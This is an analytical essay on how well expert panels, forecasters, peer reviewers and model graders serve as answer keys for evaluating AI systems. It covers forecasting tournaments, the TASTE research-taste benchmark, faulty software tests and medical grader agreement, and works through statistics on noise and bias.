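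| | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | happened |
| AI score on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% | happened |
| AI score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | happened |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | happened |
| Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
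| CO₂ captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made the experts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that predicts no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

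Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so the results gave neither side a reason to defer to the other. But this is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Thirty-eight questions are too few to measure a person's skill well, so a modest correlation would be hard to detect. The four AI questions also probably provided closer to one question's worth of evidence than four, since anyone who underestimated AI progress would have missed them all.

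In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. This seems a better use of experts than averaging 20% and 0.12%, because it replaces part of a dispute about 2100 with questions an evaluator can score in a few years.

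### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed a way to reward effort on questions that never resolve. The organiser divides forecasters with strong records into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster's prize depends on how close their answer is to the other team's median. Forecasters who expect the other team to work hard and get near the truth do best by looking for the truth themselves.

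That reasoning depends on what people expect of one another. Suppose three forecasters estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They can win by working hard and agreeing on 500 million, or by all writing down zero. Karger and colleagues argue that hard work becomes the only stable outcome if everyone knows that at least one of the three always makes an honest effort and expects careful research to lead everyone to the same answer.

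The method can also discourage people from using what only they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. Large teams reduce the problem, because someone on the other team is more likely to have found the article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

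In their first study, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered each person one of three kinds of prize, chosen at random. The scores are in standard deviations, and lower is better.

| Prize for | People | Median error, best estimate | Median error, full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
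| Being closest to the outcome | 423 | −.53 | −.61 |
| Being closest to a superforecaster panel | 428 | −.52 | −.51 |
| Winning a lottery | 433 | −.34 | −.32 |

Predicting the panel worked as well as predicting the outcome when judged on people's best estimates, and slightly less well when judged on their full range of estimates. But the questions all resolved within four weeks, and the superforecasters were very good at them, with a median of −.87 on the first measure. The experiment shows that people can forecast outcomes by predicting what an accurate panel will say, but not what happens when the panel is wrong.

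The second study used questions with no known answers. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams' rankings of the policies correlated at .83. Karger and colleagues rightly take this as a sign that the method gives stable answers. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and shared information produces agreement whether or not it is right. Several later studies found weak support for the teams' favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although most of those studies looked at looser orders.

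The forecasters also predicted total deaths, which could later be checked. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000. The actual number, about 379,000, was near the 75th percentile of their forecasts, and well-calibrated forecasters should see a result at least that high a quarter of the time. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the actual number had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September.

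In an anonymous survey afterwards, seven of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief. They put the average difference at only about 15%. The incentive to misreport would be much stronger on AI risk. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and knows that the other team will say 0.12%, maximises the prize by saying 0.12% too.

Karger and colleagues' answer is to recruit only people with excellent forecasting records, so that neither team expects the other to be biased. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues for using the method on these long-range questions, where feedback is slow and good proxies are hard to find. But the persuasion tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk, so excellent short-term records may not reassure someone who thinks the other team is wrong about 2100.

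### Expert panels on AI progress

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey that asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for forecasts about AI. An early mistake shows that using opinion in place of an outcome can cause confusion. One question was to be resolved by the panellists' own later opinions. A panellist who expected 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid progress" was predicting a vote, and may well have thought that the chance of rapid progress was 10% or 80%. After readers objected to how the results were presented, the institute revised its report and its announcement post, *Introducing LEAP*.

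Some of the panel's forecasts already look too slow. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster in a survey published in February 2026 expected AI systems to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. AI systems had matched them by July 2026. The institute's linear extrapolation from past scores, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, was closer, predicting parity in November 2026.

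*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a more recent example from Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 saw only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, but AI solved one within that time.

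AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a survey on AI in 2025 were about right on benchmark scores, but underestimated revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. The scenario *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, first estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%.

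Some researchers who spoke to Astral Codex Ten see the low forecasts as one big mistake that affected many questions at once, and expect forecasters to do better in future. Others think the usual method, starting from the historical base rate and adjusting a little, fails in a field that changes this fast. Either way, an evaluator's answer key made from superforecasters' probabilities would have been too low on many questions, and adding more questions about AI would not have cancelled the error.

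### AI systems against the best forecasters

A fair comparison needs questions whose answers the AI system can't already have seen. Several papers claim that AI beat top forecasters on questions that had resolved before the test, but *AI Forecasting in 2026* argues against trusting them because information about the outcome can leak into the AI system's research. *ForecastBench* (2024) avoids this by using only questions that are still open. In its early results, superforecasters had a Brier score of .096, the public .121 and the best models between .122 and .136, as *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* reports.

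In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all dated from 2024. The newest systems and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions, so the institute has to adjust their scores for question difficulty. The institute says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

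A reader of *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier report on the benchmark, pointed out that the human score is the median of a crowd, which usually beats any one member. That put a single model at a disadvantage in the comparison. This is less of a problem for Cassi AI's system, which combines several models.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and most entrants see the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how much seeing the price helps, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price itself would have scored about 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did slightly better,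 but neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for the number of entries tested, and the superforecasters' lead is based on only 57 resolved questions.

Metaculus has a more direct comparison, in which both sides answer the same new questions. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site had three days for each of 99 questions and could discuss them with one another. Their opponents were the ten AI systems that had done best on a separate set of questions. Metaculus took the median of each team's probabilities on yes-or-no questions and scored the AI team as

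$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{AI team's probability for what happened}}{\text{professionals' probability for what happened}}\right).$$

A score of −20 means the AI team typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did, for example 41% instead of 50%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season with a human team.

| Season | AI team's average score | AI team's probability, relative to the professionals' |
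|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The last two differences are far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI system in the summer. In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a competition open to anyone.

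The best AI systems are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Nobody has tested them properly on questions that take years. They may be weaker on conditional questions. In a Forecasting Research Institute test around late 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions.

### Expert probabilities as reference answers

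Once an AI system is as accurate as the panel, its distance from the panel reflects the panel's errors as much as its own. On the Olympiad question, for example, a system that had forecast 2.3% in 2022 would have matched the superforecasters exactly, then received a Brier score of .95 when AI won gold. A system that had forecast 50% would have been penalised .23 for disagreeing with them, but would have received a Brier score of .25 on the outcome.

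Still, a good argument for expert probabilities is that they contain less noise than outcomes. In the earlier example of events with a true chance of 30%, it took about 84 questions scored against outcomes to separate a system that says 30% from one that says 50%. If a panel's probabilities are typically within 10 points of the true chance, and are too high as often as too low, then measuring each system's distance from the panel puts the better system's lead at twice its standard error after only four questions. An evaluator also wouldn't have to wait for any of those questions to resolve.

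This works only if the panel's errors don't lean in one direction. If the panel averages 40% on these questions, the two systems tie, because each is 10 points away. If it averages more than 40%, the worse system scores better, and adding questions makes that result look more certain. The closer the systems are, the less bias an evaluator can tolerate. If two systems forecast 30% and 34%, a panel average above 32% makes the worse one score better.

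The only way to find out whether a panel is biased is to score it on similar questions that have resolved. Many political and economic questions resolve within a few months, so evaluators can use expert probabilities for a first comparison and replace them with outcomes later. Resolved questions on AI progress show a bias large enough to rule out using superforecasters' probabilities as an answer key. For risks in 2100, no comparable questions have resolved. Evaluators can report how far a system's forecast is from each group's, and keep dated copies of all the forecasts to score later. The persuasion tournament's next set of questions resolves in 2030.

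## Research and professional work judged by experts

An interest-rate forecast can eventually be checked, but it may never be clear whether a research proposal was the best one available, because nobody carries out the rejected ones. Evaluators who test AI systems on research and other professional work therefore depend heavily on specialists' opinions. Two experiments at a machine-learning conference give some of the best evidence of how much those opinions differ.

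### Two committees for the same paper

*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes an experiment at the 2014 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which two separate committees reviewed about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. The organisers divided the reviewers into two groups at random. They divided the area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, by hand so that both groups had the right expertise. In each committee, an area chair and at least three reviewers handled each paper, and its authors replied to the two committees separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee accepted it.

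The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26%. When the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). In both years, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Each committee accepted roughly a quarter of its papers. If they had accepted the same share at random, they would have disagreed on 39% of the papers in 2014 and about 35% in 2021, so kappa is about one third in both years. That is low, given that each decision drew on at least three reviews and a discussion.

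Accuracy would be a misleading measure of an AI reviewer. Suppose an evaluator scores the AI system by how often it matches one committee's decisions. On the 2021 papers, a program that rejects everything would score about 77%, as would a second committee of human experts.

The 2014 organisers later counted citations to the papers. Reviewers' scores did not correlate with citations among the accepted papers, but correlated somewhat among the rejected papers that eventually appeared elsewhere. The organisers concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones. I expect part of this difference comes from the narrow range of scores among accepted papers, and citations measure attention as well as quality. But the conclusion fits the 2021 finding that a more selective conference would probably make more arbitrary decisions.

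### Professional deliverables

Graders agreed somewhat more often in GDPval, OpenAI's comparison of AI and human professional work, where two graders gave the same judgment 71% of the time. Assuming no ties, two graders choosing by coin flip would agree 50% of the time, so 71% corresponds to a kappa of about .42.

The figure also limits the scores that a system can get. Suppose one of the two deliverables is always better, and each grader independently recognises it with probability $a$. Two graders then agree with probability

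$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.71, \quad \text{which gives} \quad a = 0.82.$$

A system's win rate would range only from 18%, if its work was never better, to 82%, if its work was better on every task.

OpenAI's reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 is above that limit, partly because it includes ties. The 71% comes from the first set of models and may be too low for later ones, since graders probably agree more when one deliverable is clearly better. Evaluators would have to measure agreement again for each generation of models to know how much grading errors affect the score.

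OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2, a successor to GDPval that covers longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark is internal, so outside researchers can't have other professionals grade the same work.

### How TASTE got its labels

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can recognise a good proposal for AI safety research. A model sees two proposals and has to predict which one an experienced researcher preferred. On 92 pairs, the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' labels 60% of the time. The estimate for human researchers is 77%.

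Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read the proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo reading and four for discussion.

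Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed on the better one 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, agreement with researchers outside their discussion pair was 49%, so discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose only among judgements made with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%. These two figures come from 70 and 58 comparisons, so the increase could easily be due to chance.

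To build TASTE, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgements. They used that researcher's preference as the label and let each proposal appear at most ten times. All 92 labels came from six of the ten researchers, and 65 came from two of them, so a high score on TASTE mostly shows that a model can predict those two researchers' preferences.

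The human figure of 77% is an estimate of how often other researchers would agree with these labels. In many pairs, the proposals answered different questions, and often no other suitable researcher had read both. In those cases, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second, and counted the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one. Suppose a strict researcher gives the first proposal a 2 and a lenient researcher gives the second a 3. The method counts this as a preference for the second, even if both researchers would have chosen the first.

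This probably makes the 77% estimate too low. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. But Baig and colleagues used the same judgements to check that their filters raised agreement, which could make the estimate too high. The estimate also depends on which pairs they removed to limit repetition. When they removed pairs at random instead, it ranged from 70% to 82%.

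Even if the 77% figure is correct, it applies only to pairs that somebody found easy, so it doesn't mean that researchers can pick the better of two typical proposals 77% of the time.

A side experiment shows what can go wrong without such filters. Researchers compared the model's proposals with paraphrased human ones, and each kind won about half the time. But the researchers agreed with one another only about half the time, so they would probably have produced the same result even if one kind had been much better. Baig and colleagues attribute the result mostly to noise.

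### What 92 pairs can show

Someone who guesses on 92 pairs has an expected score of 50%, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{92}} = 5.2 \text{ percentage points}.$$

About 95% of guessers would therefore score between 40% and 60%. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, scored at the upper edge of this range. If 19 people guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one did as well.

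The 19 models' scores look much like guessing. They averaged 52%, and their standard deviation was 5.1 points, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Models often give similar answers, which narrows the spread, so this doesn't rule out real differences between them. The best evidence that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing is that its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, and from 46% to 58% when it had to score proposals one at a time.

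The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is 17 percentage points. If all the pairs were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points and the gap would probably be real. But four proposals appear in 40 of the 92 pairs, so misjudging one of them can lower a model's score by almost 11 points. On the other 52 pairs, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, an 8-point gap that could easily be due to chance with so few pairs.

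### Readings of a score below chance

In November 2026, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun of the benchmark with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it. A low score could have several causes.

The simplest explanation is bad luck. A guesser scores 39% or less about once in 40 attempts, and more often if the results for many pairs depend on the same few proposals. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% in the original study, which Baig and colleagues treat as no better than chance.

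A model can also have a consistent preference that conflicts with the labels. This seems to have happened in the original study on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to judge a proposal by how well it answered the question, but the models often did so anyway. On these pairs, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50%, with an average of 33%. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by 17 points on average. Such a model's choices still contain information about the labels, because reversing them on these pairs would beat chance.

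The model may also have misunderstood the task. In TASTE, models are normally asked to predict what a particular researcher thought. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% with these instructions but 62% when asked for its own judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. That would fit a low score, though it is an impression from general use.

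Finally, the model could be right and the researchers wrong. *TasteVal* (2026) measures research taste by the results of experiments instead of expert opinion, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads that benchmark. Mowshowitz has doubts about this result too, because TasteVal may mostly measure experimental design and some of the answers may have leaked to the model.

But superior taste alone wouldn't explain a score below 50%. A model and a key that are each right more than half the time, and make mistakes independently, should agree on more than half the pairs, by the formula for imperfect keys. If the model is right 90% of the time and the key 55%, the expected score is 54%. A true score below 50% requires either the model or the key to be right less than half the time, or the model to do worse on the pairs that the researchers labelled correctly.

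A new set of pairs, labelled by different researchers, would rule out some of these explanations. A result caused by bad luck should disappear, while one caused by a preference for proposals that answer the question should remain but weaken when the question is hidden.

### Keys that checking can repair

In theoretical physics, an expert who disagrees with a model can end up changing the answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from specialists. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. Each has a hard-to-guess answer, usually a number. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, got 49 right.

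Astra's score was lower at first because Chandra and colleagues marked several of its answers wrong for differing from the experts' solutions. They then consulted the experts, who found subtle errors in their own work. After the corrections, Astra's answer was right in all of these cases. Two other questions hadn't fully specified which conventions to use, so the answer key now accepts each convention that the models chose.

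The corrections are still reliable even though the system under test prompted them, because a physicist can go through the calculation and find the wrong step. But rechecking only the answers where one model disagrees with the key, as some of the earlier audits did, can bias the comparison between models.

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 10 of 100 questions. Models X and Y each answer eight of those ten correctly and give the key's wrong answer on the other two, which are different questions for each model. Each model also answers 82 of the remaining 90 correctly. The evaluators recheck every question where X's answer differs from the key's, and correct the eight errors they find in the key.

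| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Score with the original key | 84% | 84% |
| Score with the corrected key | 92% | 88% |

The corrected key is much better than the original, but it now favours X. Evaluators can reduce this bias by rechecking the questions on which any model disagrees with the key, along with a random sample of those on which the models and the key agree. The bias is probably small in TheoPhysEval, since a model would have to make the same mistake as the expert to get the same wrong number. It isn't zero, because some experts used AI tools to help solve their problems.

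Software benchmarks use automated tests as the answer key, and these can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real programming tasks and runs tests on the code it writes. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having software developers screen an older benchmark for unfair tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Engineers found that at least 59% of these tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

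An engineer can repair such a test by reading the task and checking whether the rejected code meets its requirements. But the audit concentrated on tasks that a model failed, so it provides little evidence about tests that accept bad code. OpenAI also found that some of the tasks were in models' training data, which better tests can't fix. The two problems reinforce each other, since a model that has memorized the original solution will have the function name that the test requires.

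### Disputes over research taste

A second reading, clearer instructions or a literature search might also settle some of the disagreements in TASTE. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 20%, the text was confusing, the researchers were unsure how far a proposal had to answer the question, or one of them didn't know about earlier work.

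In a further 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for example about how well a technique would work in new situations. Running the experiment could show who was right, but this would take months for each pair of proposals. The result might still not show which proposal was the better choice at the time, because a project's success depends partly on luck.

In 21% of cases, the researchers gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of completing the project. One pair discussed a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) leave detectable traces. One researcher liked it as a simple and necessary first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. After discussion, they understood each other's reasons but kept their order of preference.

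The same cause partly explains why the models disagreed with the researchers. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The models' novelty ratings correlated with the researchers' labels at .36 to .51, but had little to do with which proposals the models chose. Their choices correlated with their importance ratings at .56 to .83, but those ratings hardly correlated with the labels. The models could partly recognise what the researchers valued but gave it much less weight, and no calculation shows that they were wrong to do so.

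Chandra and colleagues think that current AI agents lack physicists' taste in problems and dwell on details that people find uninteresting. They add that this view rests on experience and conversations they can't quantify, and that physicists themselves are far from agreeing on what makes a problem interesting.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses researchers' later work as ground truth instead of expert labels. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and the benchmark compares these with papers published in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. This ground truth is easy to check, but it records what a field chose to work on, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss.

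Experts in the study reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI, to test whether the models had found such overlooked ideas. The proposals that matched no human paper received the worst reviews. This is evidence that the models had not found overlooked ideas, but the test again relies on expert opinion, and reviewers who share their field's preferences may undervalue ideas the field ignored.

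## Model graders checked against experts

A language model does most of the grading in both HealthBench and VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test. Developers usually justify this by comparing the model's grades with experts' grades on a sample.

### The usual check

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes the common procedure for checking a model grader. Experts grade whichever answers are convenient, the model grades the same answers, and the developers calculate how well the two sets of grades agree. If the model agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, the model replaces the experts as grader and the developers make no further use of the expert grades.

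*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 healthcare studies used no human experts to validate the model grader, and another 21 used between one and four. With only one expert, agreement between experts can't be measured, so there is no baseline for judging the model's agreement with that expert.

A model grader that passes the check disagrees with an expert about as often as another expert would, on answers like those in the sample, but its disagreements may be more harmful. Suppose a panel considers 60 of 100 answers acceptable, and an expert and a model grader each disagree with the panel on 20 answers. If the expert is too strict on ten and too lenient on the other ten, the expert's acceptance rate is still 60%. If the grader is too lenient on all 20, its acceptance rate is 80%.

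Some evidence suggests that model graders are more lenient than experts. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians judged whether 50 AI answers dealt appropriately with gaps in the patient's information. One approved 52% of the answers and the other 70%. Four model graders were more lenient than the stricter clinician, and three of them were also more lenient than the human consensus. The evidence of leniency was weaker when the graders were compared with the other clinician, so the size of the measured bias depends on which clinicians the developers hire.

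The check also can't show that the experts are right, only that the grader applies their standard.

### How well graders agree with experts

HealthBench originally used GPT-4.1 as its grader, which newer models have long since overtaken. GPT-4.1's macro F1 against the physicians was .709. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader that always outputs "met" scores only .44 on these data, although it is right 77% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas report that the physicians' macro F1 against one another ranged from .57 to .73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

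In MedHELM, a jury of several models had an intraclass correlation of .47 with clinicians, compared with .43 between clinicians. In VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues reported an alpha of .81 between GPT-4o and the clinicians' consensus, compared with .77 among the clinicians. This comparison favours the grader, because a consensus contains fewer slips than one clinician's ratings. With GPT-4o counted as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was .76, so it agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

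*Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (October 2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and three experts check which scientific claims an answer contained. *MA-Bench* (October 2026), a test of operational planning, compared its grader with four experts.

| Test | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (GPT-4.1) | Macro F1 | .709 | .57 to .73 |
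| MedHELM (jury of models) | Intraclass correlation | .47 | .43 |
| VERA-MH (GPT-4o) | Alpha | .76 as an extra rater | .77 |
| *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Claude Sonnet 5) | Average kappa between pairs | .59 | .48 |
| *MA-Bench* | Average kappa between pairs | .40 | .43 |

All five graders agree with the experts nearly as much as the experts agree with one another, or more, but this doesn't make them equally good. Sonnet 5's .59 is much better evidence of a usable grader than the .40 in MA-Bench, even though both are near the human figure.

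A grader can also agree well with experts overall and still make the errors that matter most. *VERA-MH* (2026), a description of the suicide-risk test, concludes from its agreement figures that the grader's output can generally be trusted. Yet the clinicians' consensus rated chatbots as having "high potential for harm" 106 times, and the four graders that Bentley and colleagues tried each missed between 16 and 24 of these. A developer who relied on such a grader to decide whether a chatbot is safe to release would overlook roughly one serious problem in five.

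Agreement varies with the task too. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 had an F1 of at least .97 against one clinician on narrow tasks such as finding the final diagnosis in a text. By contrast, *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* cites a study of empathic communication in which weighted kappa between experts and models ranged from .17 to .86 across 21 qualities. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another study, in which the best of five graders reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends validating a grader separately on each criterion. That seems right, because a grader that can tell whether a reply includes a crisis number may be useless at judging its warmth.

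### Does expert disagreement cap the grader?

Borgohain and Mariathas argue that GPT-4.1's .709 probably reflects disagreement among physicians more than any weakness in the model, because physicians split on 22.5% of cases, which "mechanically" limits the score. These splits do limit the score, but the limit is well above .709.

Nearly all the cases have two physicians. When both give the same label, a grader can match both. When they split, it matches one of the two whatever it says. A grader that gets every agreed case right therefore matches

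$$77.5\% + \frac{22.5\%}{2} = 88.75\%$$

of the individual labels. The two physicians match each other on only 77.5% of cases, so parity with humans is about 11 points below the mathematical limit.

These figures measure accuracy, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4.1's F1 of .709. Given that 77% of the labels are "met", a similar calculation over all cases together gives a macro F1 of about .68 for one physician against another and about .86 for the best possible grader. HealthBench may average its scores differently, but GPT-4.1 looks much closer to a typical physician than to the best possible grader.

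It is less certain that any grader could get near 89%, because two physicians sometimes agree by luck. If physicians were evenly divided on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest, random pairs would split on 22.5% of cases, as in HealthBench. A grader could only guess on the divided cases, so it would match 55% + 22.5% = 77.5% of labels on average, the same as a physician. If instead about 13% of physicians dissented on every case, pairs would also split 22.5% of the time, but a grader that always gave the majority answer would match 87% of labels on average. The realistic limit is between 77.5% and 87%, and finding it would take labels from more than two physicians per case.

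MedHELM's jury could probably also agree more closely with clinicians. Its intraclass correlation with them was .47, whereas a grader that always gave the true score would reach about .60, assuming that clinicians differ only through random error and that the .47 compares the jury with individual clinicians.

*MA-Bench* similarly says that the experts' kappa of .42 limits how well anyone can validate a grader against them. But its grader has a kappa of .54 with the experts' majority label. Low agreement makes individual experts a less reliable standard, but averaging their ratings or taking a majority vote makes the standard more reliable. The .54 may be slightly too high, because the developers chose the grader's instructions using the same sample of 190 items and left out the 26 on which the experts split two against two.

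### How disputed items help a poor grader

Experts and guessers score similarly on cases that divide experts, so a sample with many such cases can make a poor grader look human-level. In an invented example, experts match one another on 95% of clear cases and the grader matches them on 75%, but on disputed cases both rates are 50%.

| Share of disputed cases | Expert with expert | Grader with expert | Gap |
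|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.5% | 72.5% | 18 points |
| 50% | 72.5% | 62.5% | 10 points |
| 90% | 54.5% | 52.5% | 2 points |

The grader is equally bad in every row. With a few hundred cases, nobody could detect the gap in the last one.

In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), two human readers and several models judged what became of past research questions in astronomy. The humans' kappa with each other was only .17. Every model agreed better than that with the more expert reader, but the study concludes that no model agreed reliably with either human. A developer who tested only for parity with human agreement would have accepted all the models.

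The formal replacement test in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* has the same weakness. It checks whether the model matches the remaining experts about as well as each expert does, with an allowance of 0.2 in the model's favour. Sonnet 5 passed for all three experts, but according to the study, the test gets easier as a panel disagrees more, so passing is not proof that the grader is adequate. Agreement among the study's experts ranged from an alpha of .75 on sepsis to .20 on immunology, so the same grader would face a much harder test on sepsis than on immunology.

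Developers can guard against this by setting a minimum level of agreement in advance and reporting the grader's results on clear cases separately. A grader that fails on the clear cases isn't ready, even if it does well on the rest.

### Mistakes and preferences in common

A grader can also pass because it repeats the experts' mistakes, just as an AI system can score well by repeating the mistakes in an answer key. Training a grader on expert labels makes this more likely. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one grader for *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark, on more than 52,000 physician-labelled decisions. As their main grader they used GPT-5.1, which had not been trained on those labels, partly to avoid relying on a model specialised to the benchmark. This reduces the risk, but GPT-5.1 may still have learned common medical mistakes from other texts. A more direct check is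 to insert known errors into some answers and see whether the grader and the experts find them.

When experts have two defensible views, checking model graders against them tends to select a grader that follows the more common view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded 15 answers to the Thai bar exam. They agreed well where the regulations prescribed how to grade. Where the regulations did not, one examiner read the standard differently from the other two. Of the 26 models, 22 graded in or near the range of those two, and none reproduced the third examiner's grades. Larger and more expensive models came no closer to the third examiner's view. Three examiners are too few to show which reading is more common, and half the profession could easily share the third's.

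Agreement among several graders is weak reassurance. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of .21 between the errors of ten graders. The number of independent graders that would provide as much information is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times .21} = 3.5.$$

The dependence was stronger among the more accurate frontier models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the calculation ignored the shared errors.

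Model graders also share preferences that experts don't. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two graders agreed with each other on every quality of a literature review, including those on which they matched experts poorly. The paper suggests that both may reward polish over substance. *WHO PREFERS STRUCTURED REASONING?* reports that graders from three developers all preferred analyses produced with a set of structured prompts, while domain experts were divided.

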